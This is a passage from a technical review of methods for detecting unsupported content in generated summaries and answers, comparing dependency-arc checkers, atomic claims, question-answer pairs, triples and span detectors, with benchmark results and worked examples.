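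They give no figure for how often a low arc score in a real summary correctly locates an error. The 88.4% accuracy comes from paraphrases with automatic labels, and the ranking results use only the average over all arcs, which can be right even if individual scores are wrong. Measuring this would require summaries with human labels on each arc. Cattan and colleagues point out that such labels require annotators with linguistic training, which is why researchers had used formal units like arcs only in automatic detectors trained on synthetic data.

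Benchmarks have since moved to other units. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts current hallucination benchmarks into those that label whole responses, spans of text, separate claims, or several levels at once, and none of its categories covers arcs. To compare an arc detector with current systems, a researcher therefore has to convert its verdicts into one of these units. *Mycelium* treats such conversions as part of what a benchmark measures, so the score would reflect the conversion rule as well as the detector.

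Converting an arc into a span is difficult because an arc involves two words, and often only one of them is wrong. When the arc from "praised" to "Tuesday" fails, the detector could highlight the verb, the day or both. If Reed had actually criticised the plan, the arcs from "praised" to "Reed", "plan" and "Monday" should all fail, even though those three words are correct. A reader could guess from the pattern that the verb is wrong, but the model doesn't score the verb by itself.

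## How training labels decide which errors an arc checker finds

Maynez and colleagues' annotators had highlighted the unsupported words in 2,500 XSum summaries. In 2021, Goyal and Durrett converted those highlights into arc labels to test whether detectors trained on artificial errors find the errors that summarisers really make. Such detectors worked moderately well on CNN/DailyMail but did little better than guessing on XSum.

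### From highlighted words to arc labels

Goyal and Durrett compared two artificial sources of training data with the human one. The first used FactCC's rules, which mostly swap names, numbers and pronouns, and supplied about 50,000 examples for each news collection. For the second, a paraphrasing model rewrote each article's human-written reference summary. Goyal and Durrett kept the tenth-best version, which is likely to contain errors, and labelled its arcs automatically, much as they had in 2020. This gave 40,000 examples per collection. The human source had only 2,000 of the highlighted XSum summaries for training and 500 for testing.

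Swaps and highlights mark words, so a rule has to turn those marks into arc labels. The rule labels an arc non-entailed if its head or dependent is in a marked span, and entailed otherwise. For example, if the day is wrong in "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday" and "Tuesday" is marked, the rule correctly labels only the arc from "praised" to "Tuesday" as non-entailed.

The rule works less well when each word is fine but the combination is wrong. In "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan", an annotator would probably highlight "Dee Park's". The rule then marks the arcs between "Dee" and "Park" and between "Park" and "plan" as errors, although the source mentions Dee Park and Park's plan. It marks the arc from "praised" to "plan" as correct, although this is the relationship the source does not support. A detector trained on these labels learns which words annotators highlight, and those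 words do not always show which relationships the source entails.

### Which errors do summarisers make?

To see whether the artificial errors resemble real ones, Goyal and Durrett classified the errors in 100 XSum summaries generated by BART and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries generated by ten models. Their main categories are errors about entities, events and other noun phrases, each either intrinsic or extrinsic. In one source article, Apple's lawyer Paul Anastassiou discusses a network run by the company Telstra. A summary that mentions "Paul Telstra" has an intrinsic entity error, and one that reports a press conference absent from the article has an extrinsic event error.

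On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. Errors were much rarer on CNN/DailyMail, where only 14% of summaries had any, and most were intrinsic errors about events. FactCC's rules produce few intrinsic event errors, and almost all of those come from swapped pronouns.

These counts are rough. When both authors labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on which spans were errors 74% of the time. The CNN/DailyMail summaries also came from older models than BART, so the contrast between the datasets may partly come from differences between the models. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) pooled several sets of human annotations and put the extrinsic share at about 70% on XSum and 50% on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum figure is in line with the earlier count, but the pooled data do not confirm that CNN/DailyMail errors are mostly intrinsic. Annotators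 disagree even about a single model. Two annotated sets include BART's XSum summaries, but Goyal and Durrett's has more intrinsic errors and the other has more extrinsic ones.

### Artificial and human labels compared

Goyal and Durrett trained three detectors on each source of data, all starting from ELECTRA, as in 2020. One classifies the summary as a whole. The other two classify individual arcs, one trained on arc labels and the other only on labels for whole summaries. Both arc models reject a summary if any arc fails, whereas the 2020 model averaged its arc scores. They also accept 512 word pieces instead of 128, enough for a good part of an article.

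The table gives balanced accuracy on human-labelled summaries. The artificial training data came from the same news collection as the test summaries, while the human labels came only from XSum.

| Training data | Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swaps | Whole summary | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Entity swaps | Arcs, summary labels | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| Entity swaps | Arcs, arc labels | 76.7% | 51.2% |
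| Paraphrases | Whole summary | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| Paraphrases | Arcs, summary labels | 71.1% | 51.6% |
| Paraphrases | Arcs, arc labels | 72.1% | 53.0% |
| Human highlights | Whole summary | 55.9% at most | 65.6% |
| Human highlights | Arcs, summary labels | 55.9% at most | 70.9% |
| Human highlights | Arcs, arc labels | 55.9% at most | 78.7% |

The detectors trained on artificial data scored between 91% and 98% on new artificial examples, even for XSum. They did not score as well on real errors because those errors differed from the artificial ones.

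The artificial labels are also unreliable on XSum, because both methods start from the journalists' own summaries and treat them as supported, although those summaries often contain unsupported details. Training therefore teaches the detector to accept many details of the kind it should reject in the test. This probably accounts for part of the failure, along with the lack of extrinsic errors among the swaps.

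The CNN/DailyMail scores also depend partly on human labels. During training, accuracy on artificial examples rose steadily while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated. Goyal and Durrett used a human-labelled validation set to pick the best checkpoint, so someone with only artificial data might have ended up with a worse detector.

The arc model trained on 2,000 human-labelled examples scored about 25 points higher on XSum than the versions trained on 40,000 or more artificial ones. But its training summaries also came from the same four summarisation models and the same journalists as the test summaries, so both contained the same kinds of errors. On CNN/DailyMail, where it did not have this advantage, no detector trained on human labels scored above 55.9%, and those trained on artificial data did much better. Matching the training errors to the test errors seems to matter more than whether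 people supplied the labels.

However, a detector may not need labels for every summariser. In another experiment, Goyal and Durrett trained the arc model without summaries from one of the four XSum models, then tested it on that model's summaries. Balanced accuracy was between 74% and 85%, about the same as when training included some of that model's summaries. The training data still contained other summaries of the same articles, which made the test easier.

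### Results on other benchmarks

The original 2020 arc model, which learned from paraphrases, had the same difficulty with XSum when Laban and colleagues tested it independently on their benchmark. It scored 75.9% on Kryściński and colleagues' CNN/DailyMail summaries but only 50.8% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. Its scores on the other four datasets were between 62% and 70%. The 128-word-piece limit in its training may have contributed, but it can't fully explain the result, because the 2021 models trained on paraphrases accepted longer inputs and did hardly better.

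The 2020 model's AUC on the XSum summaries was 0.41, so it usually scored an unsupported summary higher than a supported one. This is unlikely to be chance, because the test included roughly 130 supported summaries. Reversing every score would have given an AUC of 0.59, slightly better than the simpler version of SummaC. The model's tendency to give low scores to new words would explain an AUC near 0.5, because supported XSum summaries also use many new words, but it does not obviously explain a lower one.

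The arc model trained on human labels did better. Tang and colleagues, who include Goyal and Durrett, tested it on summaries from BART and other models newer than those in its training data. It scored 70.2% on XSum, significantly higher than the other eight detectors they tested, four of which used ChatGPT. On CNN/DailyMail it scored 65.4%, behind two detectors that compare answers to questions, but the differences were within the margin of error.

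That is still about ten points above the 55.9% from 2021. The summaries are different, but the threshold probably also contributes to the gap. About nine in ten of the XSum summaries in the training data contain an error, which biases the model toward predicting errors. Without an adjusted threshold, it will reject too many CNN/DailyMail summaries. Tang and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data.

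### Learning about arcs from summary labels

Highlighting words takes more work than giving a summary one label. Goyal and Durrett therefore designed a training objective that needs only the single label, which they call weak supervision. It relies on two assumptions:

- If the source supports a summary, it entails every arc in it.
- If the source does not support a summary, at least one arc fails, and that arc does not occur in the source.

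Let *F* be the set of arcs that must be entailed. For a supported summary, *F* contains all the arcs. For an unsupported summary, it contains those that also occur in the source, and *N* contains the rest. Let Π(*F*) be the product of the model's "entailed" probabilities over all the arcs in *F*, and Π(*N*) the same for *N*. If the arc verdicts are independent, each product is the probability that every arc in its set is entailed. For an unsupported summary, training maximises

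*L* = log Π(*F*) + log(1 − Π(*N*))

The first term rewards the model for accepting all the arcs in *F*. The second rewards it for rejecting at least one arc in *N*, since 1 − Π(*N*) is the probability that at least one of them is not entailed. For a supported summary, *N* is empty and only the first term applies.

Suppose the summary "Ann Reed applauded Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday" is labelled "unsupported". Three of its arcs are new, linking "applauded" to "Reed", "plan" and "Tuesday". If the model gives each a probability of 0.9, then Π(*N*) is 0.73 and the chance that at least one fails is 0.27. Lowering the "Tuesday" arc to 0.1 raises that chance to 0.92. Lowering the "plan" arc instead would have the same effect, because the label does not show which arc is wrong. The model has to learn this from other examples, such as supported summaries in which a synonym like "applauded" is correct.

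If the summary had kept the verb "praised", the arc to "Tuesday" would be the only new one and the objective would identify the error exactly. But if every arc in an unsupported summary also occurs somewhere in the source, as in "Ann Reed praised Dee Park's plan", *N* is empty and no set of verdicts satisfies both assumptions. The model therefore cannot learn from this objective to catch errors that only recombine existing arcs.

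This experiment also compares arcs with whole summaries more cleanly than the 2020 one, in which the two models had different training examples. Here both models learned from the same 2,000 summaries with the same labels, and the arc model scored 70.9% against 65.6% for the whole-summary model. Arc labels added another eight points. Only about one in ten of these summaries is fully supported, so around 50 test examples determine half of each score, and the margin of error is about six points. The five-point gain from judging arcs could be chance, though arcs also did better with summary labels on CNN/DailyMail, by about three points with entity swaps and seven with paraphrases. The 13-point gain from arcs and arc labels together is much less likely to be chance.

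### How well the human-trained model locates errors

Highlights also make it possible to measure how well a model locates errors. Goyal and Durrett count a word as unsupported if any arc attached to it fails. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that are errors, recall is the share of errors that the model flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
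|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on arc labels | Arc | 69.7% | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| Trained on summary labels | Arc | 54.9% | 76.6% | 63.9% |
| Trained on arc labels | Word | 57.5% | 74.7% | 65.0% |
| Trained on summary labels | Word | 56.2% | 62.3% | 59.1% |

Training on arc labels mainly improves arc-level precision. The model trained only on summary labels finds almost as many faulty arcs but flags many more correct ones.

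Converting arcs back into words causes part of the low word precision. In the sentence about Reed and Tuesday, the failed arc flags "praised" as well as the wrong day, so even a perfect arc model would have a word precision of 50% on that sentence.

The arc model's F1 on words, 65.0%, is also only about two points higher than a program would get by flagging every word. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of datasets with highlighted errors, includes about 2,000 of the same XSum summaries. On average, 9.5 of the 20.5 words in each are unsupported, so flagging every word would give a precision of about 46%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 63%. The arc model's precision is about 11 points higher, so it does locate errors to some extent, but four in ten of the words it flags are supported. The arc scores need similar caution, because one highlighted word makes every arc attached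 to it count as an error.

### Ignoring unsupported words when training a summariser

Imperfect localisation can still be useful for cleaning training data. A summariser normally learns to predict every word of the reference summary, whether or not the article supports it. Goyal and Durrett ran their detector over the XSum reference summaries and removed the flagged words from the training objective:

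*L* = Σ *M*ᵢ × log *p*(*S*ᵢ | *D*, *S*₁ … *S*ᵢ₋₁)

*S*ᵢ is the *i*th word of the reference summary and *D* is the article. *M*ᵢ is 0 if the detector flags the word and 1 otherwise. The summariser still uses a flagged word as context for predicting the next one, but the flagged word does not count towards the training objective.

They trained BART this way on 50,000 examples and compared the results with those of ordinary training and of loss truncation, which drops whole examples that the model predicts worst.

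| Training method | Words flagged by the detector | Summaries flagged by the detector | Human factuality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Ignoring flagged words | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The first two columns of results are weak evidence, because the detector that chose the words to ignore also graded the summaries. A summariser could score well just by avoiding whatever the detector flags. The human ratings don't have this problem. Seven crowd workers judged each summary of 50 articles as factual or not, and the average share of "factual" votes rose by nine percentage points. However, most votes were still "not factual", and 50 articles is a small sample.

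For this experiment, Goyal and Durrett chose the detector checkpoint that did best on their test data. Its word recall was 83.9% and its F1 71.3%, compared with 74.7% and 65.0% for the ordinary checkpoint. The higher figures therefore overestimate its performance on new summaries. The human ratings are less affected because they measure the summariser's output. However, a developer without labelled test data could not have picked this checkpoint and might see a smaller gain.

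### Does artificial training data transfer better now?

Detectors trained largely on artificial data have since become much better on XSum. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of MiniCheck and three of their own detector on the XSum summaries in Tang and colleagues' collection. All six had a balanced accuracy between 70% and 75%, compared with 73.1% for the arc model trained on human labels when Tang and colleagues tuned its threshold for each dataset.

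One likely reason is that the artificial errors differ. FactCC changes only the output, while MiniCheck and FactCG also remove information from the source, so the claim contains something the source lacks, as in an extrinsic error. But the newer detectors also have three to seven times as many parameters as the 2021 models and were trained on human-written NLI examples too, so the artificial data can't explain all of the improvement.

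Artificial claims are still simpler than real ones. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o to count how many linked facts from the source a supported claim combines. Only one fact was needed for 71% of the claims in part of MiniCheck's training data, compared with 43% to 51% of the claims written by language models in RAGTruth. To make harder examples, they extracted a network of entities and relations from a document, had GPT-4o write a claim covering a chain of three or four relations, and then deleted one relation from the document. They also made examples by converting existing questions that require several facts. With two of their three base models, this extra data raised CNN/DailyMail scores by eight to ten points and XSum scores by one point or less. With the third, it raised XSum scores by four points and CNN/DailyMail scores by almost nothing. They ran each experiment only once, so the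 differences between base models may be noise.

These benchmark scores may also overstate the detectors' ability. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), most of LLM-AggreFact, which includes these XSum summaries, requires little more than finding and matching the relevant passage. Lei and colleagues tested deeper understanding with claims that need several pieces of evidence. Their detectors both accepted the claim with all the evidence and rejected it with a necessary piece removed in only 24% to 34% of cases.

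The mixture of errors in the training data still matters for current models. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) trained language models to check claims against long documents. Artificial data that combined contradictions with unsupported additions helped more than additions alone. The gains were modest and inconsistent, and were largest when the artificial examples supplemented human-written ones. *PrefixNLI* (2025) also combines two sources of errors. The first is real errors in summaries by language models, where GPT-4 marked the wrong spans instead of human annotators. The second is subtle errors that GPT-4 was asked to write.

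The frequency of errors in the training data matters as well as their kind. Huang and Lane examined PsiloQA, a detector trained on examples of which 96% contain hallucinations. It flagged too much on other datasets, with an F1 for highlighted words of 0.55 on the error-filled XSum summaries but 0.05 on RAGTruth's summaries, where errors are rare. Belikova and Rykov explain that PsiloQA's training data contains real model errors, made when models had to answer questions without the necessary context. A detector trained on RAGTruth's human labels had the opposite problem, scoring 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.36 on the XSum ones. Human labels thus gave no more protection against a change of dataset than they had in 2021.

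A detector trained on artificial errors can nevertheless catch natural ones, though with many false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector, trained only on artificial errors, that looks for false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. In 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 errors that human annotators had identified, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 250 sound reviews, so only about 7% of its warnings were correct.

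## Other units smaller than a sentence: claims, triples, question-answer pairs and spans

Judging an arc such as "praised → Tuesday (time)" takes some knowledge of grammar, so researchers have also tried units that anyone can read. Most of these are either larger than an arc or harder to trace to the output's words. The table shows how the error in "Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday" might appear in each unit, where the correct day is Monday.

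| Unit | Piece that fails | Minimal? | Readable alone? | Traceable to words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency arc | praised → Tuesday (time) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atomic claim | Ann Reed praised Bo Lind's plan on Tuesday. | Often not | Yes | Not directly |
| Question-answer pair | When did someone praise something? On Tuesday. | Usually | Mostly | Yes |
| Triple | (Reed's praise of the plan, happened on, Tuesday) | Usually | Mostly | Only if the system records the words |
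| Triple with qualifiers | (Ann Reed, praised, Bo Lind's plan), time: Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Span | Tuesday | Yes | No | Yes |

### Atomic claims

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) set the pattern for checking claims. A language model splits the output into "atomic facts", short sentences that should each convey one piece of information. A second language model checks each fact against passages from a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of facts that are supported. The model being evaluated can therefore raise its score by writing less, as Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua*.

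This procedure does not specify how much one short sentence may contain. Cattan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an article about a man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but a post-mortem could not establish whether it was the main cause of his death. An inquest was due to open, and then adjourn, the following Tuesday.

A summary of this article makes three mistakes. It describes the man as having died of measles, it has the inquest already open and adjourned, and it has the examination trying to find out how he caught the illness. Cattan and colleagues had GPT-4o split the summary with FActScore's instructions, then judged the five claims themselves:

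| Claim | Supported? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| An inquest into the death of a man has been opened. | No | It had not opened yet |
| The man died of measles. | No | The cause of death was unknown |
| A post-mortem examination was conducted. | Yes | |
| The post-mortem examination failed to establish how he got measles. | No | It was looking for the cause of death |
| The inquest has been adjourned. | No | It had not opened yet |

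Only one claim in five passes, although much of the summary is right. "The man died of measles" contains two relations, that the man died and that measles killed him, and the source supports only the first. Someone who sees only that the claim failed cannot tell whether the death itself is wrong or just the cause. The mistake about the inquest also counts twice, because the splitter happened to put "opened" and "adjourned" into separate claims.

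### Question-answer pairs

Cattan and colleagues designed QASemConsistency to make the units smaller and more regular. A parser finds each event word in the output, either a verb or a noun such as "death". For each participant and circumstance of the event, it writes a question and takes the answer from the output. For "praised" in the Reed sentence, the pairs would be "Who praised something? Ann Reed", "What did someone praise? Bo Lind's plan" and "When did someone praise something? On Tuesday". Each pair corresponds roughly to one statement in the neo-Davidsonian notation described earlier.

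The vague words "someone" and "something" keep errors out of the questions. Older question-generating detectors tend to copy the rest of the sentence into each question. In the measles example, one such detector produces a question about what had opened into the death of a man who died of measles, so the question already contains two of the summary's mistakes. That detector also passes one item in five.

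These are the pairs that QASemConsistency produces for the same summary:

| Event word | Question | Supported? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| died | Who died? | Yes | A man |
| died | How someone died? | No | From measles |
| failed | What failed to do something? | Yes | A post-mortem examination |
| failed | What did something fail to do? | No | To establish how he got the illness |
| got | Who got something? | Yes | A man |
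| got | What did someone get? | Yes | The illness, measles |
| opened | What has been opened? | No | An inquest into the death of a man |
| establish | What didn't establish something? | Yes | A post-mortem examination |
| establish | What didn't something establish? | No | How he got the illness |
| examination | Who was examined? | Yes | A man who died of measles |
| examination | When was someone examined? | Yes | Post-mortem |
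| examination | Why was someone examined? | No | To establish how he got the illness |

Seven of the twelve pairs pass. (Cattan and colleagues omitted a few others for brevity.) The man's death now passes and its cause fails, whereas the claim did not separate the two.

The score still depends on how the parser splits the text. Three of the five failed pairs repeat the same mistake about the purpose of the examination, because three event words are connected to it. A pair can also pass even though its answer contains an error. The pair "Who was examined? A man who died of measles" counts as supported because the man was examined, even though the description of him is wrong.

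### What people agree on when they label pairs

Because the pairs are in plain language, Cattan and colleagues could hire crowd workers to label them. The workers first checked whether the source mentioned or implied each answer. If it did neither, every pair with that answer was automatically marked as an extrinsic error. The workers then judged the remaining pairs, and the majority of three workers decided each label.

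The resulting collection has 3,098 pairs from 74 XSum summaries, about 35 biographies and 41 answers from AI search engines. A sentence produced 6.3 pairs on average, compared with 4.1 claims under FActScore's approach. For 27% of the event words, some pairs passed and others failed. With any unit that keeps an event whole, each of those events would get a single verdict.

Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for the summaries, just under 0.8 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. Annotators of earlier benchmarks reached 0.58 when labelling sentences and 0.35 when highlighting words in CLIFF, the collection from which Cattan and colleagues took their summaries. Cattan and colleagues attribute the better agreement to the small units, but their workers also received detailed training and personal feedback, which may explain part of it.

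The pairs also helped people notice errors. CLIFF's annotators had highlighted nothing in 20 of the 74 summaries, but ten of those contained at least one pair that the new workers rejected. On inspection, seven of the ten did have errors, two were debatable and one was the workers' mistake. In one of the seven summaries, the United States leaves talks meant to broker a ceasefire in Syria, but the talks in the article were meant to sustain one. That difference is easier to notice when answering a question about why the country suspended its participation than when reading the full sentence.

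Cattan and colleagues then tested whether the share of supported pairs matches people's overall impressions. Annotators rated, on a five-point scale, which of two outputs was more consistent with the same source. For 37 pairs of summaries, the difference in the share of supported pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with these preferences, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Scores from CLIFF's highlighted words had a correlation of only 0.11. The comparison is not entirely fair to highlighting, because CLIFF's labels came from different annotators who often disagreed with one another.

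On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlations were 0.71 for question-answer pairs, 0.67 for FActScore and 0.81 for the older question-generating method. With so few cases, these differences mean little. The evidence that question-answer pairs beat highlighted words is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they beat claims.

### How well do models judge question-answer pairs?

All the results so far use human labels. Cattan and colleagues also gave the pairs to existing verifiers, without training them on the new format. In the table, TRUE and TrueTeacher are NLI models with 11 billion parameters each, and Gemma 2 and GPT-4o are prompted language models. The figures are balanced accuracy.

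| Verifier | Summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| TrueTeacher | 68.9% | 71.7% | 57.8% |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 70.0% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

MiniCheck does best among the NLI models despite being the smallest. TrueTeacher's AUC on search answers is 0.81, so its score of 57.8% there is mostly due to a poorly placed threshold. The biographies are easiest, partly because 15% of their pairs come from simple statements such as "Roselyn Sanchez is an actress", on which GPT-4o scored 89%. When GPT-4o's verdicts replaced the human labels, the correlation with people's preferences on summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.54. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

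The annotators could also see the whole output beside each pair, while the NLI models used as verifiers received only the source and the pair. If the Swansea article had mentioned a second man who did die of measles, "How someone died? From measles" would be true of him, and a verifier could reasonably accept it. Using "someone" keeps errors out of the question but also removes the person's identity.

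Rewriting the pairs as statements, such as "John ate something", lowered Gemma 2's balanced accuracy by three to six points. Cattan and colleagues think question words like "who" and "where" indicate which relation the verifier should check. But some of the loss may come from mistakes by the small, 2-billion-parameter model that rewrote the pairs.

The parser scored an F1 of 75.9% on verbs and 72.4% on nouns against human-written pairs, so it misses some relations and gets others wrong. It also produces no questions for adjectives. If the source mentions John's red car and the output says that John's blue car was damaged, the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car" combines correct information about the damage with the wrong colour. A dependency parse has a separate arc between "car" and "blue", so arcs are the finer unit here.

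### HallDetect: checking claims against source chunks of several sizes

HallDetect, like FActScore, checks plain claims, but it uses a much smaller verifier. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed it to run on one consumer graphics card. A compressed language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters extracts up to ten claims from the output, without access to the source. The prompt instructs the model to keep each claim exactly as written, even if it seems wrong, because the verifier could not catch a mistake that the model had already corrected.

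An NLI model with 435 million parameters does the checking. To avoid long premises without losing evidence spread over several sentences, HallDetect divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. This gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. With *E*(*k*, *c*) and *C*(*k*, *c*) for the probabilities that chunk *k* entails or contradicts claim *c*, the score is

score(*c*) = maxₖ *E*(*k*, *c*) − maxₖ *C*(*k*, *c*)

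The two maxima can come from different chunks. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate the method with an article about a city's new transit plan, using made-up probabilities. In the article, the mayor supports the plan, but the summary says she opposed it. The strongest support for this claim is 0.18 and the strongest contradiction 0.86, so the score is −0.68. The summary also says the new stations will have underground parking, which the article never mentions. That claim scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. In both cases, HallDetect can show the reviewer the relevant chunks.

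If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole output. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the output if the mean is 0.5 or lower. This rule treats contradictions more strictly than additions. The verifier should classify an invented detail as neutral, with low probabilities for both entailment and contradiction, so its score could fall slightly above zero as easily as below. If nine claims score 0.9 and an invented one scores 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.62 and HallDetect does not flag the output.

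Using 31 chunks also gives the verifier 31 chances to find a false contradiction. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that pronouns are the main difficulty, because a claim or chunk that contains "she" without the person's name can seem to contradict the rest.

HallDetect was tested on four benchmarks, with three different models extracting the claims. The table gives F1 for detecting outputs that contain hallucinations, both for HallDetect and for the same NLI model given the whole source and the whole output at once.

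| Benchmark | HallDetect | Same NLI model, uncut texts |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |
| Summaries with planted errors | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |

The gain comes from catching more errors, but HallDetect also raises more false alarms. On CNN/DailyMail, recall rose from 52% to between 96% and 100%, while precision fell from 83% to between 58% and 64%. Judging from other results in the paper, flagging every summary might have scored as high as 0.70 to 0.74 on this data, so HallDetect may have only a small advantage over not checking at all. On the dialogue summaries, more than three quarters of its warnings were wrong.

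The comparison also can't separate the effect of cutting the output from that of cutting the source, because HallDetect does both. NLI models of this kind are known to perform poorly on whole news articles, so cutting the source may account for much of the gain. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge this and say the most important next experiment is a comparison with MiniCheck, the closest existing system.

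### Triples, with and without qualifiers

RefChecker (2024) replaces free sentences with triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, located in, Europe). The fixed form limits how much each unit can hold, but it has no natural place for a date or a condition. VeriScore (2024) instead keeps such details inside full sentences.

Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, combines the two. It writes simple facts as triples and adds qualifiers when a fact depends on a time, place, cause or other condition. They compare the three systems on a short text that says France is in Europe and has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments.

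| Information | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | (France, located in, Europe) | First sentence | (France, is located in, Europe) |
| Population | (France, has population of, 64.5 million) | Second sentence | (France, has population of, 64.5 million) |
| Year | (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026) | Second sentence | Qualifier of the population triple |
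| Exclusion | (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments) | Second sentence | Qualifier of the population triple |

RefChecker's population triple is hard to judge alone, because a source that counts the overseas departments will give a higher number and a verifier may then reject a correct figure. The figure also appears in three of the four triples, so a single error in it can cause three failures. VeriScore checks the second sentence as one claim, so if only the year is wrong, the whole sentence fails and the text scores 1/2, although three of its four pieces of information are right.

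TriQua gives the verifier a triple together with all its qualifiers, so the context is there when the verifier needs it. If the source does not support the fact, the verifier must also quote the part that is wrong, and a program matches the quotation to the triple or one of the qualifiers. Each triple and each qualifier then counts as one unit:

TriQuaScore = supported units / all units

If the year is wrong, the French text scores 3/4. Duplicate units count only once. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says Ronaldo won two trophies with the club Corinthians. TriQua extracts a triple for each trophy and attaches the club to both as a qualifier, which makes three units rather than four because the qualifier is repeated.

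Liu and colleagues tested the three systems on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Human annotators had already labelled the atomic facts in each biography, which gave a reference score for the systems to predict. The table shows the results with the largest Qwen3.5 model as both splitter and verifier.

| System | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
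| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.879 | 8.5 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.858 | 9.0 |
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.873 | 8.2 |

TriQua had the smallest average error with all five language models that Liu and colleagues tried, but the differences were small, and RefChecker ranked the biographies better with three of the five. The reference score also suits TriQua because the score is a share of small facts, and a system that counts units of about the same size will tend to produce similar numbers whether or not it finds the right errors. When Liu and colleagues counted each triple and its qualifiers as one unit, TriQua's average error rose to 9.2 points, worse than VeriScore's.

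In a second test, which is more informative about the representation itself, two language models judged whether the extracted facts kept the meaning of the original text. For biographies, all three systems preserved the meaning about 99% of the time. For longer answers on subjects such as psychology and virology, the figures were 91–93% for RefChecker, 96–97% for VeriScore and 98–99% for TriQua. RefChecker also extracted only about half as many facts from these answers as the other two. Plain triples therefore seem adequate for "who, what, where" statements but not for abstract ones. One of the judges was the model that had extracted the facts, but the other judge ranked the systems in the same order.

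VeriScore's facts were the easiest to understand without the original text, but some included context that the text did not contain. According to Liu and colleagues, TriQua's verifier examines every qualifier, so it can be too strict and reject facts over details that don't matter.

### From a failed triple back to the text

TriQua's verifier identifies the faulty part of a fact, but a reader still has to find that part in the output. *Enoki* (September 2026) describes a system that avoids this step by tying each triple to words in the output from the start. When a triple fails, the system can mark those words directly, and the same verdicts can be used to check claims. The paper reports that the system localises errors better than competing systems and performs close to strong claim checkers while using fewer resources.

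Enoki can extract triples with a large language model, with grammatical rules, or with a small encoder that learned from the large model's triples. The documentation for the encoder, s-nlp's *Enoki OpenIE Encoder*, shows what it extracts from a sentence about Apple buying Beats Electronics for $3 billion in 2014:

- (Apple, acquired, Beats Electronics), with a confidence of 0.97
- (Apple, acquired for, $3 billion), with a confidence of 0.93

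Neither triple includes the year, so if the output had given 2015 instead, both would pass and the error would go unnoticed. The example keeps only triples with a confidence of at least 0.7. A lower threshold might recover the date, along with more doubtful triples. A dependency parse attaches every word to something, so the date will always be in at least one arc, although an arc checker can still misjudge it.

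When a triple fails, as when an arc fails, it is unclear which part is wrong. If only the price is wrong in ("Apple", "acquired for", "$3 billion"), marking the whole triple also flags two correct parts.

*Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir, 2025) uses a similar method based on semantic roles, the phrases that fill positions such as the doer, object or time of an event. An NLI model compares each phrase with retrieved text. The system then adjusts the results using a language model's word probabilities and marks the phrases that score poorly. The roles are the same relations that Cattan and colleagues express as questions.

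### Marking spans directly

A detector can also mark unsupported words directly, without first extracting claims, triples or question-answer pairs from the output. In one common design, an encoder reads the source and the output together and classifies each word piece of the output as supported or unsupported. Neighbouring unsupported pieces form a span. In another design, a language model quotes the unsupported passages, and a program finds them in the output. Both designs avoid the risk of losing details during extraction.

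However, a span does not express a relation. In the measles summary, CLIFF's annotators highlighted "how he got the illness". Those words also imply, correctly, that the man had the illness. The mistake is the link between those words and the examination, and highlighting cannot show that link.

Training a direct detector requires many examples with marked spans. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, produced them automatically in 14 languages for their PsiloQA dataset, at far lower cost than human annotation. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, report that a small encoder trained on this data reached an overlap of 0.707 on the English test set, while a general language model with 32 billion parameters, given a few examples, reached 0.400. Overlap here is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the reference,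 divided by the number marked by either. The encoder has probably learned where the labelling program tends to start and end spans, which the general model had little chance to learn from a few examples.

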